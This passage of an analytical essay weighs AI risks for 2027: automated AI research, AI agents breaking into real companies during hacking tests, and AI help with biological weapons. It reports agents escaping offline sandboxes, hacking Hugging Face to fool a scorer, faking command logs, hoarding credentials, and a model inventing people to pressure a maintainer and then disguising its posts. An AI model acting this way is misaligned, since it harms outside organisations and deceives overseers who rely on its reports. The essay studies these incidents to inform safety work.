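Much of this disagreement is about how well faster researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Under Cotra's square-root rule, extra speed always helps, but with diminishing returns, so making researchers a hundred times faster would make the search for better methods ten times as fast, even with no extra compute for experiments. The opposite extreme is to assume that every useful experiment needs a fixed amount of compute. In that case, once the chips are fully busy, faster researchers only add to the queue of experiments waiting to run. Real research is probably in between. Better judgement about which experiments to run would save compute, but some ideas work in small models and fail in large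 ones, and the only way to find out is to train a large model.

METR found no obvious bottleneck, which counts against Erdil's view, but only for the next year and at roughly the present pace. A shortage that is barely noticeable when research goes twice as fast could be severe when it goes ten times as fast.

The evidence from revenue is mixed. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8 times a year in the spring of 2026. But by November, Patel was asking Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. Customers may take time to find uses for better models, or the companies may not have enough chips to serve everyone. Many of the gains may also be in abilities that raise test scores but matter less to businesses.

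### Work that is hard to score

That last possibility is central to an essay by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, from 10 November 2026. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the idea that it could automate AI research, but they don't assume this would lead to superintelligence. They think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than its abilities will.

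Such a gap might exist because a company can train a model on a million maths problems, using a computer to mark the answers, but can't do the same for deciding whether a merger is wise, since the results take years to become clear and nobody can rerun the merger. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic's models are also improving twice as fast at other tasks.

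Whether this stops the loop depends on which kind of work AI research is. Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, addressed this question in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel 2026). Cindy Wu, a critic, had told him that the hard part is defining a good measure of progress. If researchers choose a poor one, the AI learns to get high scores without gaining the ability they wanted.

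Patel replied that AI research has plenty of good measures of progress. Researchers can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Improvements made for one task also tend to help with others. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it turned out to work for many other tasks. If so, AI could become superhuman at AI research first, because the results can be checked, and then use that ability to fix its weaknesses elsewhere.

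Wu also objected that progress depends on data. Patel and a Princeton student had found that better data explained more of the improvement in basic language-model training since 2019 than better model designs did. This seems to support Wu, but most of the gains from better data came from filtering it better and generating artificial text. AI researchers can do both without expertise in any other field, so an automated researcher presumably could too.

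Patel concedes that today's systems can solve famous mathematical problems but can't do his video editing, and that they are still worse than people at almost everything. He is betting that this will change quickly once AI can do the research, while Kapoor and his co-authors leave open the possibility that it won't. Nobody has yet seen an AI close such a gap by itself. The objection seems strongest against the 2027 date, because even a successful loop would take time to extend its gains from mathematics and code to everything else that clever people do.

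The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects a much longer wait. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expects AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, and the median superforecaster expects this by 2047, in both cases assuming that it happens this century.

Those dates are hard to compare with Jurkovic's. The word "every" makes the milestone demanding, since one especially difficult occupation could delay it for years after AI had surpassed the best scientists. The milestone is easier in another way, because it compares AI with 90th-percentile professionals rather than the best in the world. The panel also answered in April and May, about six months before METR's report. Some members would probably give earlier dates now, but one redacted report about one company wouldn't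 be enough to move an estimate from 2050 to 2027.

Jurkovic's claim, as Faisal reported it, still holds up. Almost everyone who has looked closely at METR's findings gives superhuman AI by the end of 2027 a chance too large to ignore, and even Erdil, despite his doubts, doesn't rule it out. But the higher estimates depend on a doubling that may have other causes and on there being no bottlenecks, which outsiders can't verify. A reader who takes both sides seriously might put the chance at about one in ten. Someone planning a career or a pension would do better to treat 2027 as an early possibility than as the expected date.

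### What to watch for in 2027

Several developments in the coming year would help to show who is right.

| Where to look | A sign that superhuman AI is close | A sign that it is further off |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, now rising by about 29 points a year | The rise keeps getting steeper | The rise stays at 29 points, or falls back towards the earlier 15 or so |
| Other AI companies | OpenAI, which had its doubling in 2024, speeds up again | Each company speeds up only once |
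| Jobs at AI companies | They stop hiring researchers because models choose and run the experiments | They still compete for the best researchers |
| Chips | Methods improve faster without extra compute for experiments | Experiments pile up waiting for chips |
| Open-ended work | AI improves at jobs like video editing as fast as it does at maths | The gap keeps growing |

The index is the most direct test of the loop. A steady rise of 29 points a year would mean that Anthropic's models are improving quickly but that each gain isn't speeding up the next. One would expect that pattern if reasoning training caused the first doubling. A second doubling, to nearly 60 points a year, would be hard to explain by reasoning training.

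Some impressive achievements won't help to settle the argument. If AI can beat every game on Steam by next December, that will fit Kokotajlo's view, but Erdil predicted it too. A year without superintelligence wouldn't refute Christiano either. If Erdil's figures imply about a 5 per cent chance of superintelligence that year, compared with Christiano's 33 per cent, then a year without it is only about 1.4 times as likely on Erdil's figures as on Christiano's (95 per cent against 67 per cent).

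The public will also see much of this evidence late, because most people can judge only the models that companies release, and the models doing the research may be months ahead. Outsiders would learn more from a second METR assessment in 2027, with fewer redactions, than from any new product.

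## AI out of control in critical infrastructure

An AI system breaking into critical infrastructure has the clearest precedents of the three dangers Jurkovic named. During 2026, AI agents from four companies got into the computers of outside organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. No account reports a death or an agent reaching the controls of a power grid, a water supply or a hospital.

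Faisal wrote that Jurkovic pointed to incidents in which AI systems "were reportedly used to hack several companies". That wording doesn't distinguish attacks directed by people from break-ins that AI agents carry out unprompted, and only the unprompted ones are evidence about AI getting out of control. When a criminal uses AI to steal passwords, the AI is doing what its user wants, and the police have someone to look for. But if an agent breaks into a company during a test because that looks like a way to pass, nobody wanted the attack, and the same thing could happen wherever people run similar agents.

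### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. Each agent had to break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents got online anyway and shared what they found on an unauthorised message board.

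About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the inquiry by METR and Redwood Research. The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and collected credentials for its internal systems. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator rights over a group of OpenAI's own research computers.

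Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July, a day after a security alert. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reported that Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials and found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

The agents' motive was to cheat on the test. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within four hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had also read a paper about the test, and concluded that the automatic scorer would fail anyone who had obviously cheated. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

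OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found the flag. The agents spent days attacking a company to earn marks, although they already had them.

Nothing in this looks like a plan to seize power, but two details of OpenAI's account are worrying. One agent noted in its reasoning that it shouldn't do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Then another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent treated the post as permission. Others had stopped working on their own tasks and were gathering access and credentials because the group might find them useful. AI safety researchers have long argued that a system with almost any goal would benefit from acquiring access and resources, and these agents began doing so when their goal was only to pass a test. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to obstruct the others.

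Greenblatt and his colleagues also looked for deception, and found that agents had deliberately faked the record of what a command did in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts they studied. All the fakes they saw were crude trials, easy to notice and usually aimed at the automatic scorer. Agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. One of the most serious examples was a harmful code change with an innocent-sounding description.

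Those findings cover only part of the episode. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the independent analysis as 91 pages long, but only three people worked on it, and they spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to beSpacific's repost of *Brief independent investigation* (2026). They studied mostly a single week, although the agents had been using such boards since May and were still inside OpenAI's systems after the 13th. They couldn't question the model behind about 95 per cent of the activity because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

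They also needed AI to read the transcripts, which cost about $400,000 at list prices, and relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report pointed out that the AI's first summary of that harmful code change didn't make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. METR found no sign that the AI did this on purpose. Even so, the finding that the model "rarely seemed motivated to deceive" covers only one week and doesn't support a general claim about its character.

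OpenAI didn't quite lose control under the definition given earlier, because staff stopped the agents once they understood what was happening. But they had failed to notice the problem sooner. An OpenAI team had seen message-board activity in late May, but the people handling a related fault in early July didn't grasp its significance. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitoring, which it hadn't applied to these tests, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

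### Anthropic's four break-ins

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. It checked 141,006 test runs and, on 30 July, described three break-ins in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

In all four cases, Anthropic had given its model Claude the same kind of flag-finding exercise, built by an outside firm called Irregular. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation with no internet connection, but someone had mistakenly left the connection open. The instructions did not limit where Claude could look for the flag.

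| Model | What it did | Known harm | When the target looked real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one | Took credentials and several hundred rows of customer or business data; deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, a public library of Python software | The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour; Claude then entered a security company's database | Repeatedly argued that everything was simulated, and carried on |
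| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorised access | Eventually concluded that the target was real, and stopped |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties after it was unable to abort its task | Unauthorised access | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in the same depth |

In July, Anthropic called these break-ins closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, since Claude had relied on a false statement about the internet. It withdrew that interpretation on 9 September and now attributes the break-ins to two faults in the models: "biased reasoning", which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

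The change came from experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model at various points and edited what it could see to make the target look increasingly real. Mythos 5 became more willing to admit that it might do real harm, but it attacked about as often as before and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the history were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

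In July, Anthropic had taken some comfort because the internal research model stopped its attack by itself. But when researchers reran the moment where it stopped, the model continued the attack most of the time.

Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise in any of the four cases, no cooperation between agents and no attempt to hide anything. It then built a simulation of the Mythos 5 scenario to test newer models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. That is an improvement, but the rate is still too high for use near critical infrastructure such as a water treatment plant. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently.

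### A British test, and cases at Meta and Google

A fifth case involving Claude is harder to explain as a mix-up. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given several of them internet access and asked them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of its 122 runs. Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tenth was one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

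In the worst of them, Mythos 5 tried to slip harmful code into a public software project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, invented several people, and had them press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone objected in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans* reported that it also told people the code had been an innocent mistake. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

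AISI concluded that the agent deceived people to finish its task, without being told to. In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test to find out whether the model had thought its targets were imaginary (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They found that Mythos 5 often claimed its targets were simulated, for reasons that didn't hold up. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

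Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026). There appears to be no study of those models' reasoning comparable to the OpenAI and Anthropic investigations, so the two cases provide little evidence about intent, but they make it hard to blame the problem on one company's training methods.

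### Attacks by people using AI

Human attackers caused more visible disruption this autumn, some of it with AI's help. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). The agency found nothing new in the methods, but the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. Good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

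The FBI's warning of 5 December is closer to Jurkovic's subject. According to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (December 2026), AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. "Targeting" may mean anything from scanning a utility's website to breaking into its control systems, and critical infrastructure includes banks and telephone networks as well as power stations. The warning shows that attackers are interested in critical infrastructure, but not that they can shut any of it down.

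Companies that sell AI models see some of this misuse themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that its staff disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud and surveillance.

In the attack on French supermarkets, unknown hackers took over refrigeration systems in hundreds of shops and raised the temperature to as much as 50°C, which spoiled food and started fires. The head of one chain, Intermarché, put its losses at tens of millions of euros in a single day. Landymore (2026), in *AI Experts Already Doomsday Prepping*, thought the hackers had probably used AI to some degree, because so many programmers do, but nobody has confirmed it. Even if they did, the attack is an example of people using AI as a tool to do harm.

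Jurkovic's remark that the damage has been mostly financial fits such attacks better than the agents' own break-ins. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents stole data and credentials and left other people to clean up, and the companies did not estimate the cost of this in their accounts.

### The November outages

Outages in email, flights and banking in November made some people wonder whether AI was already disrupting daily life. AI is suspected of causing those outages, but this has not been established.

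Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195* on 19 November that such incidents had risen again that week, and that most came with assurances that no cyberattack was involved. The official explanations were that AI had overloaded a system, or that a system had crashed because its operators had to patch it in a hurry. He added "All good", which suggests that he didn't fully believe them. His doubt is understandable, since a company under attack has reasons to keep quiet, but it isn't evidence of an attack.

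If the official explanations are true, AI contributed to the November outages without attacking anyone. Large numbers of AI agents can overload a service through ordinary use. AI also finds security flaws quickly, which leaves operators less time to test patches before installing them, and a badly tested patch can ground flights, as a hacker can. Both problems could get worse in 2027 if AI improves as fast as METR's figures suggest. But neither involves an AI out of control, so the outages would not be proof of the first danger Jurkovic describes.

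Settling the cause of any one outage would require its operator to publish a technical account of what failed first. Until then, the accurate description is "cause disputed" or "AI traffic blamed".

### From a break-in to mass deaths

To kill large numbers of people, a cyberattack has to cut off a service they need to stay alive and keep it cut off while the operators of that service try to restore it. The table lists the steps, with one column for AI agents acting on their own and one for human attackers.

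| Step | AI acting on its own | People |
|---|---|---|
| Break into an outside organisation | Yes, several times in 2026 | Yes, routinely |
| Keep access after defenders try to remove it | Partly: OpenAI's agents got back online after a repair in July, but OpenAI didn't yet know what it was dealing with | Yes |
| Reach the controls of power, water or hospital systems | No known case | Yes |
| Interrupt an essential service | No known case; agents did crash an internal OpenAI service | Yes |
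| Defeat manual fallback across a whole region | No known case | No known case |
| Delay recovery for weeks | No known case | Yes, at single organisations |

By 4 July, agents had put so much load on an internal OpenAI software service that it stopped working, though they weren't trying to break it. In a hospital, the same kind of accident could cut off access to patient records or laboratory results, so a careless agent could be dangerous even if it isn't hostile.

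Accidents of that sort tend to be short, though, because engineers notice that something has stopped, disconnect the cause and restart the system. To cause a blackout lasting weeks, an attacker would have to resist the repairs, and an agent that is only trying to pass a test has no reason to do so. That would take either a human attacker who wanted the damage or an AI with goals of its own that treated the engineers as an obstacle. Jurkovic fears the second possibility, and none of this year's investigations found it.

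Manual fallback is the other large barrier. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, an attack that Lee, Assante and Conway (2016) reconstructed in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*. Workers went to the substations, operated the switches by hand and restored power within hours, although the companies' control software stayed impaired for much longer. Recovery would be harder for a utility that had cut its field staff or whose equipment no longer had hand controls. It would also be harder if attackers had physically wrecked equipment, because a replacement for a large transformer can take more than a year to arrive.

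Hospitals are less well protected. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) estimated that ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, led to the deaths of 42 to 67 Medicare patients in American hospitals between 2016 and 2021. Medicare is the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. Cyberattacks can therefore already kill without help from advanced AI, but these deaths were few and spread over several years.

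### How many people a blackout kills

On 14 August 2003 a power failure hit about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada. New York City, with about eight million residents, lost power for roughly a day. Anderson and Bell (2012), in *Lights Out*, found about 90 more deaths in the city than expected for those dates, most from illness and some from accidents.

Ninety deaths among eight million people is about 11 per million. If the rate were the same nationwide, a one-day blackout across the United States would kill nearly 4,000 people. That would be a national tragedy, but with far fewer deaths than a pandemic.

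The harm from a power outage depends on how long it lasts. After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in September 2017, parts of the island had no electricity for most of a year. *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria* (Santos-Burgoa et al., 2018) estimated 2,975 extra deaths by the end of February 2018, in a population of about 3.3 million. *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore et al., 2018), a household survey, found that homes had gone an average of 84 days without power and 68 without water by the end of 2017. Relatives blamed about a third of the deaths reported in the survey on delayed or interrupted medical care.

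| | New York, 2003 | Puerto Rico, 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Time without power | About a day | Months, for many homes |
| Extra deaths | About 90 | 2,975 |
| Extra deaths per million people | About 11 | About 900 |
| The same rate across the United States | Nearly 4,000 | About 300,000 |
| People affected for deaths to pass COVID's recorded 7.1 million | More than the world's population | About 7.9 billion |

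The Puerto Rican rate is a rough guide at best. It may be too high, because the hurricane also destroyed roads and houses, which a cyberattack wouldn't do. But the mainland could send Puerto Rico fuel, doctors and generators. If a whole continent lost power, nobody nearby could send much, and deaths might rise much faster as water pumps stopped and hospitals ran out of fuel.

Still, the last row shows that no blackout has come close to causing "more deaths than corona", as the headline puts it. A failure with Maria's death rate would have to cover nearly the entire world to kill that many people. But a day-long blackout in one large city could be enough to cause "mass casualties".

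Jurkovic thought another hack like the one at Hugging Face was ten times as likely by July 2027 as a power cut of more than a day for over 10 million people. At New York's rate, such a power cut would kill about 110 people if it ended soon after the first day.

### The case for shrugging, and the reply

A sceptic can explain most of this year's break-ins without supposing that AI escaped control. The developers told their models to hack, and had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Anthropic's instructions gave Claude false information about the internet, and Claude got in with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, without hiding anything. In OpenAI's later experiments, models were more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT customers get. On this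 view, the lesson of 2026 is that developers should check the network connections before testing a model's ability to hack.

Much of that is right, and it should reassure people who worry that everyday chatbots are about to attack infrastructure. But it explains some of the incidents better than others. OpenAI had blocked internet access, and its agents found previously unknown flaws that let them get around the restrictions. AISI allowed internet access but never suggested that the project's maintainers were part of the exercise. The false instructions matter most in Anthropic's case, but even there Mythos 5 kept attacking after researchers had made the truth much clearer.

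The absence of concealment also applies only to Anthropic's four cases. Mythos 5 invented people and rewrote its own posts in the AISI test, and OpenAI's agents practised faking their records. Together, these cases show that some models hid what they were doing in some tests, when hiding seemed useful, but they don't support a general claim about whether AI does so.

Familiar methods are less comforting than they sound, because weak passwords are common outside laboratories too. An agent that can break into three organisations using such methods could presumably break into a badly run utility. But if the British agency is right that ordinary good practice stops nearly all AI-assisted attacks, a utility that follows it is much safer today than Jurkovic's first danger might suggest, at least until models get better at finding unknown flaws.

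The sceptical account is weakest on where these events happened. Customers' safeguards don't protect against a model that only its developer's staff can use, and the strongest models are restricted to staff for months before release. UK AISI drew attention to the risk from capable agents working inside laboratories, as distinct from the risk of criminals using public models. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) makes a related point about everyday use, where people increasingly leave agents to do long tasks unsupervised.

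The record so far supports a fairly narrow version of Jurkovic's warning: AI agents will sometimes attack real organisations to finish a task, and their developers may not notice for days. To cause mass deaths in 2027, an agent would have to reach equipment that none is known to have reached, and then keep control of it even though engineers on site can operate the switches by hand. That is possible, and worth spending money to prevent, but this year's incidents give no reason to think it likely. In the AISI case, the harmful code failed because a volunteer, who didn't know they were acting as a safety check, read it carefully and refused to approve it. AISI described the margin between failure and success as narrow in several of its cases.

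## Biological weapons made with AI

Unlike a blackout, which is limited to the area the grid serves, a contagious disease can keep spreading long after the attack, so biological weapons are the danger on Jurkovic's list that most directly supports a comparison with COVID. Researchers can study part of this danger safely by giving people harmless laboratory work, letting half of them use AI, and counting how many in each group succeed. The largest trial of this kind found little effect, but it tested models from the summer of 2025, and the companies behind today's strongest models treat them as able to help an amateur make a known biological weapon.

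### COVID's death toll as a yardstick

The official count of COVID deaths leaves out many people who died without being tested, and people who died of other causes because hospitals were full. To include them, the World Health Organization estimated excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number expected in normal times. PAHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) gives the estimate for 2020 and 2021 as 14.9 million, with a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million. That is nearly three times the official count for those years and about one in 500 people worldwide, according to Medical Xpress' *COVID killed some 15 million in 2020-21* (2022).

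To match that toll, a disease would need to infect about 1.5 billion people if it killed 1 per cent of them, or about 150 million if it killed 10 per cent.

The headline about AI causing more deaths than COVID is very unlikely to come true without a pandemic, because an attacker using a disease that doesn't pass from person to person would have to expose every victim directly. The anthrax letters posted to American newsrooms and senators in 2001, for example, killed five people. Jurkovic gave such a pandemic only a 1 per cent chance of starting by July 2027. A smaller outbreak could still disrupt life more than COVID did if it frightened governments into harsher restrictions.

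### How uplift at one stage changes the whole

An attacker generally has to know what to do, obtain the materials, carry out the laboratory work and release the result. Failure at any stage stops the attack.

Researchers usually express uplift as a ratio. If 5 in 100 people finish a task using the internet, and 10 in 100 finish it using the internet and AI, the uplift is twofold. Researchers use the internet as the baseline because an attacker without a chatbot would still have a search engine.

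As an illustration, if a beginner had a one-in-ten chance of getting through each of the four stages, the chance of getting through all of them would be one in 10,000. If AI made success at the first stage four times as likely, the overall chance would rise to four in 10,000, and the beginner would still almost certainly fail. The same help would matter far more if thousands of people tried, or if it went to someone who already had the materials and the skill.

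### Knowledge and planning

The easiest way to test a model's knowledge is to ask it questions that experts have also answered. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, has a virology test for this. Each question describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements, and an answer earns credit only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. The 36 virologists who took the test scored 22 per cent on average. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was beating 94 per cent of virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026).

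Many models can now do this. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection reported scores of 48 to 61 per cent for 13 models on a related test about human pathogens. Human experts scored 31 per cent.

The table shows how GPT-6 Astra did on four tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September. The expert score is roughly what the best fifth of experts reach, except in the third row, where it is based on the experts' most common answer to each question.

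| Test | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems (322 questions) | 56% | 63% | 31% |
| Mistakes in published laboratory procedures (108) | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Know-how that people rarely write down (60) | 63% | 90% | 80% |
| Mistakes in unpublished procedures (156) | 48% | 63% | 36% |

Astra's true ability probably lies between its two scores, since it wouldn't have answered every refused question correctly. The second row is surprising because Astra beats most virologists on hard questions, yet is only about as good as the median expert on mistakes in ordinary published procedures. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the median expert's score as 42 per cent.

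A high score also doesn't show that a beginner could get useful answers from the model. Experts wrote the questions in technical language and included the details that matter. Someone new to a laboratory may not know which details to include.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) therefore tested people as well as models. Its 57 participants were all beginners in biology. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy and answered written questions over two months, while 47 with scientific or technical backgrounds did tasks that required programming. Across eight sets of tasks, all on a computer, people with AI were about four times as accurate as people with only the internet, but they often did worse than the AI alone.

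Anthropic has found a similar pattern in planning. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the company's April 2026 system card, reports that in a virology exercise, people without AI earned an average of 27% of the available marks, while the best AI-assisted group earned 68%. People using the newest model still made an average of 4.3 critical mistakes, so a plan may fail even when AI has greatly improved it.

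### Laboratory skill

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on practical work. One of its two senior authors, Luca Righetti, works at METR, as Jurkovic does. The team recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Each had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus used was harmless.

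The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use search engines, Wikipedia and YouTube. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour lesson in using chatbots, but nobody taught them the laboratory work.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for finishing the three core tasks | 27% | 12% |
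| Finished the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Finished the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Biology experts and superforecasters made the forecasts in the top row, and they greatly overestimated how well both groups would do. AI users did better at growing cells, but the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. They finished that task about six days sooner on average, and across the main tasks a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the team pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, AI seemed to make success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

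Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Watching someone perform a laboratory technique may teach it better than reading instructions. The models also often gave wrong technical details, which a beginner would struggle to spot.

The trial found no significant difference, but so few people finished that it could have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. Smaller trials are also inconclusive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that an Anthropic laboratory trial with eight people found no evidence of uplift, and that a pilot with ten people leaned in AI's favour but was too small to settle the question.

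The Boston trial could overstate or understate how much AI would help a real attacker. An attacker would have to buy materials, set up a laboratory and join the steps into one project, none of which the participants had to do. But 40 per cent of the AI users never showed a model a photograph of their work, and more practised users might have got more help. The models are also about a year and a half old. OpenAI's GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks, and companies have released several stronger generations since. One of the people who ran the trial wrote in GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* that nobody yet knows whether such studies overstate or understate AI's effect in the real world. He wants new studies about every six months.

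There is a bigger gap in the evidence on how much AI helps people with scientific training. A microbiologist who has never worked with viruses already knows how to keep cells alive. She may only need help with the part outside her field, and models are good at giving that kind of help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a research review, describes AI as a possible bridge between neighbouring specialities. No large laboratory trial seems to have tested how much AI helps people like her.

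### How the leading companies rate their models

OpenAI rates a model "High" for biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT Agent was the first product to receive that rating, in July 2025. At the time, OpenAI called the rating a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could give such help. OpenAI still applies its High safeguards to Astra.

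OpenAI's next level, "Critical", covers harder work such as designing something new. Astra scored below the threshold on all four current tests for it. OpenAI based the thresholds on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and expects to change them.

Anthropic has a similar pair of levels, CB-1 and CB-2. In its *System Card* (2026), the company treated its September models as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, but not as able to replace rare experts. It reached the same conclusion about CB-2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quoted results from an exercise in which specialists worked with the new model on viruses that infect bacteria. Of 16 participants, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But no report in this series of exercises has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the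 model was poor at judging which ideas were new and which details mattered.

Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision but complained that the company hadn't made clear what score would have changed its decision. That is a serious weakness in a safety threshold, because a company under pressure to release a model can always decide that the latest increase was too small to count.

Both companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, separate programs that look for such requests and block them. Anthropic also offers its strongest model in two forms. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strict biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for the more permissive Mythos 5.2.

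A vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question, which makes it hard to block only the attacker. Anthropic concluded that an earlier model, Fable 5, could give a malicious person abilities they couldn't find anywhere else, but its filters were also blocking legitimate scientists. In August the company cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85 per cent, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. If the filters now separate the two groups better, the change reduces safety only slightly, but outsiders can't easily check whether they do.

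Safeguards also differ between companies. *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star in April, mentioned a study in which Google's latest model was worse than other leading chatbots at refusing high-risk biological questions. Google said its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions that the newspaper had asked about.

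### Models that anyone can download

Most of these protections work only while the model stays on its developer's computers. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy. The developer can't watch how people use it, block an account or take the model back, and a skilled user can retrain it to stop refusing.

OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Like the other models in OpenAI's comparison, they scored above the human average on virology questions and below the experts at correcting laboratory procedures. In the Boston trial that same summer, stronger models with their filters off made little measurable difference to beginners, so the gpt-oss models probably added little danger by themselves.

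Closed models have usually been only months ahead of open ones. When an open model catches up with Fable 5, a malicious person will be able to use that model instead, and Anthropic's filters on Fable 5 will no longer make much difference. Restrictions on closed models are still worthwhile because they give governments and DNA suppliers time to strengthen the later barriers, but governments and suppliers have to use that time.

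### How near the danger is

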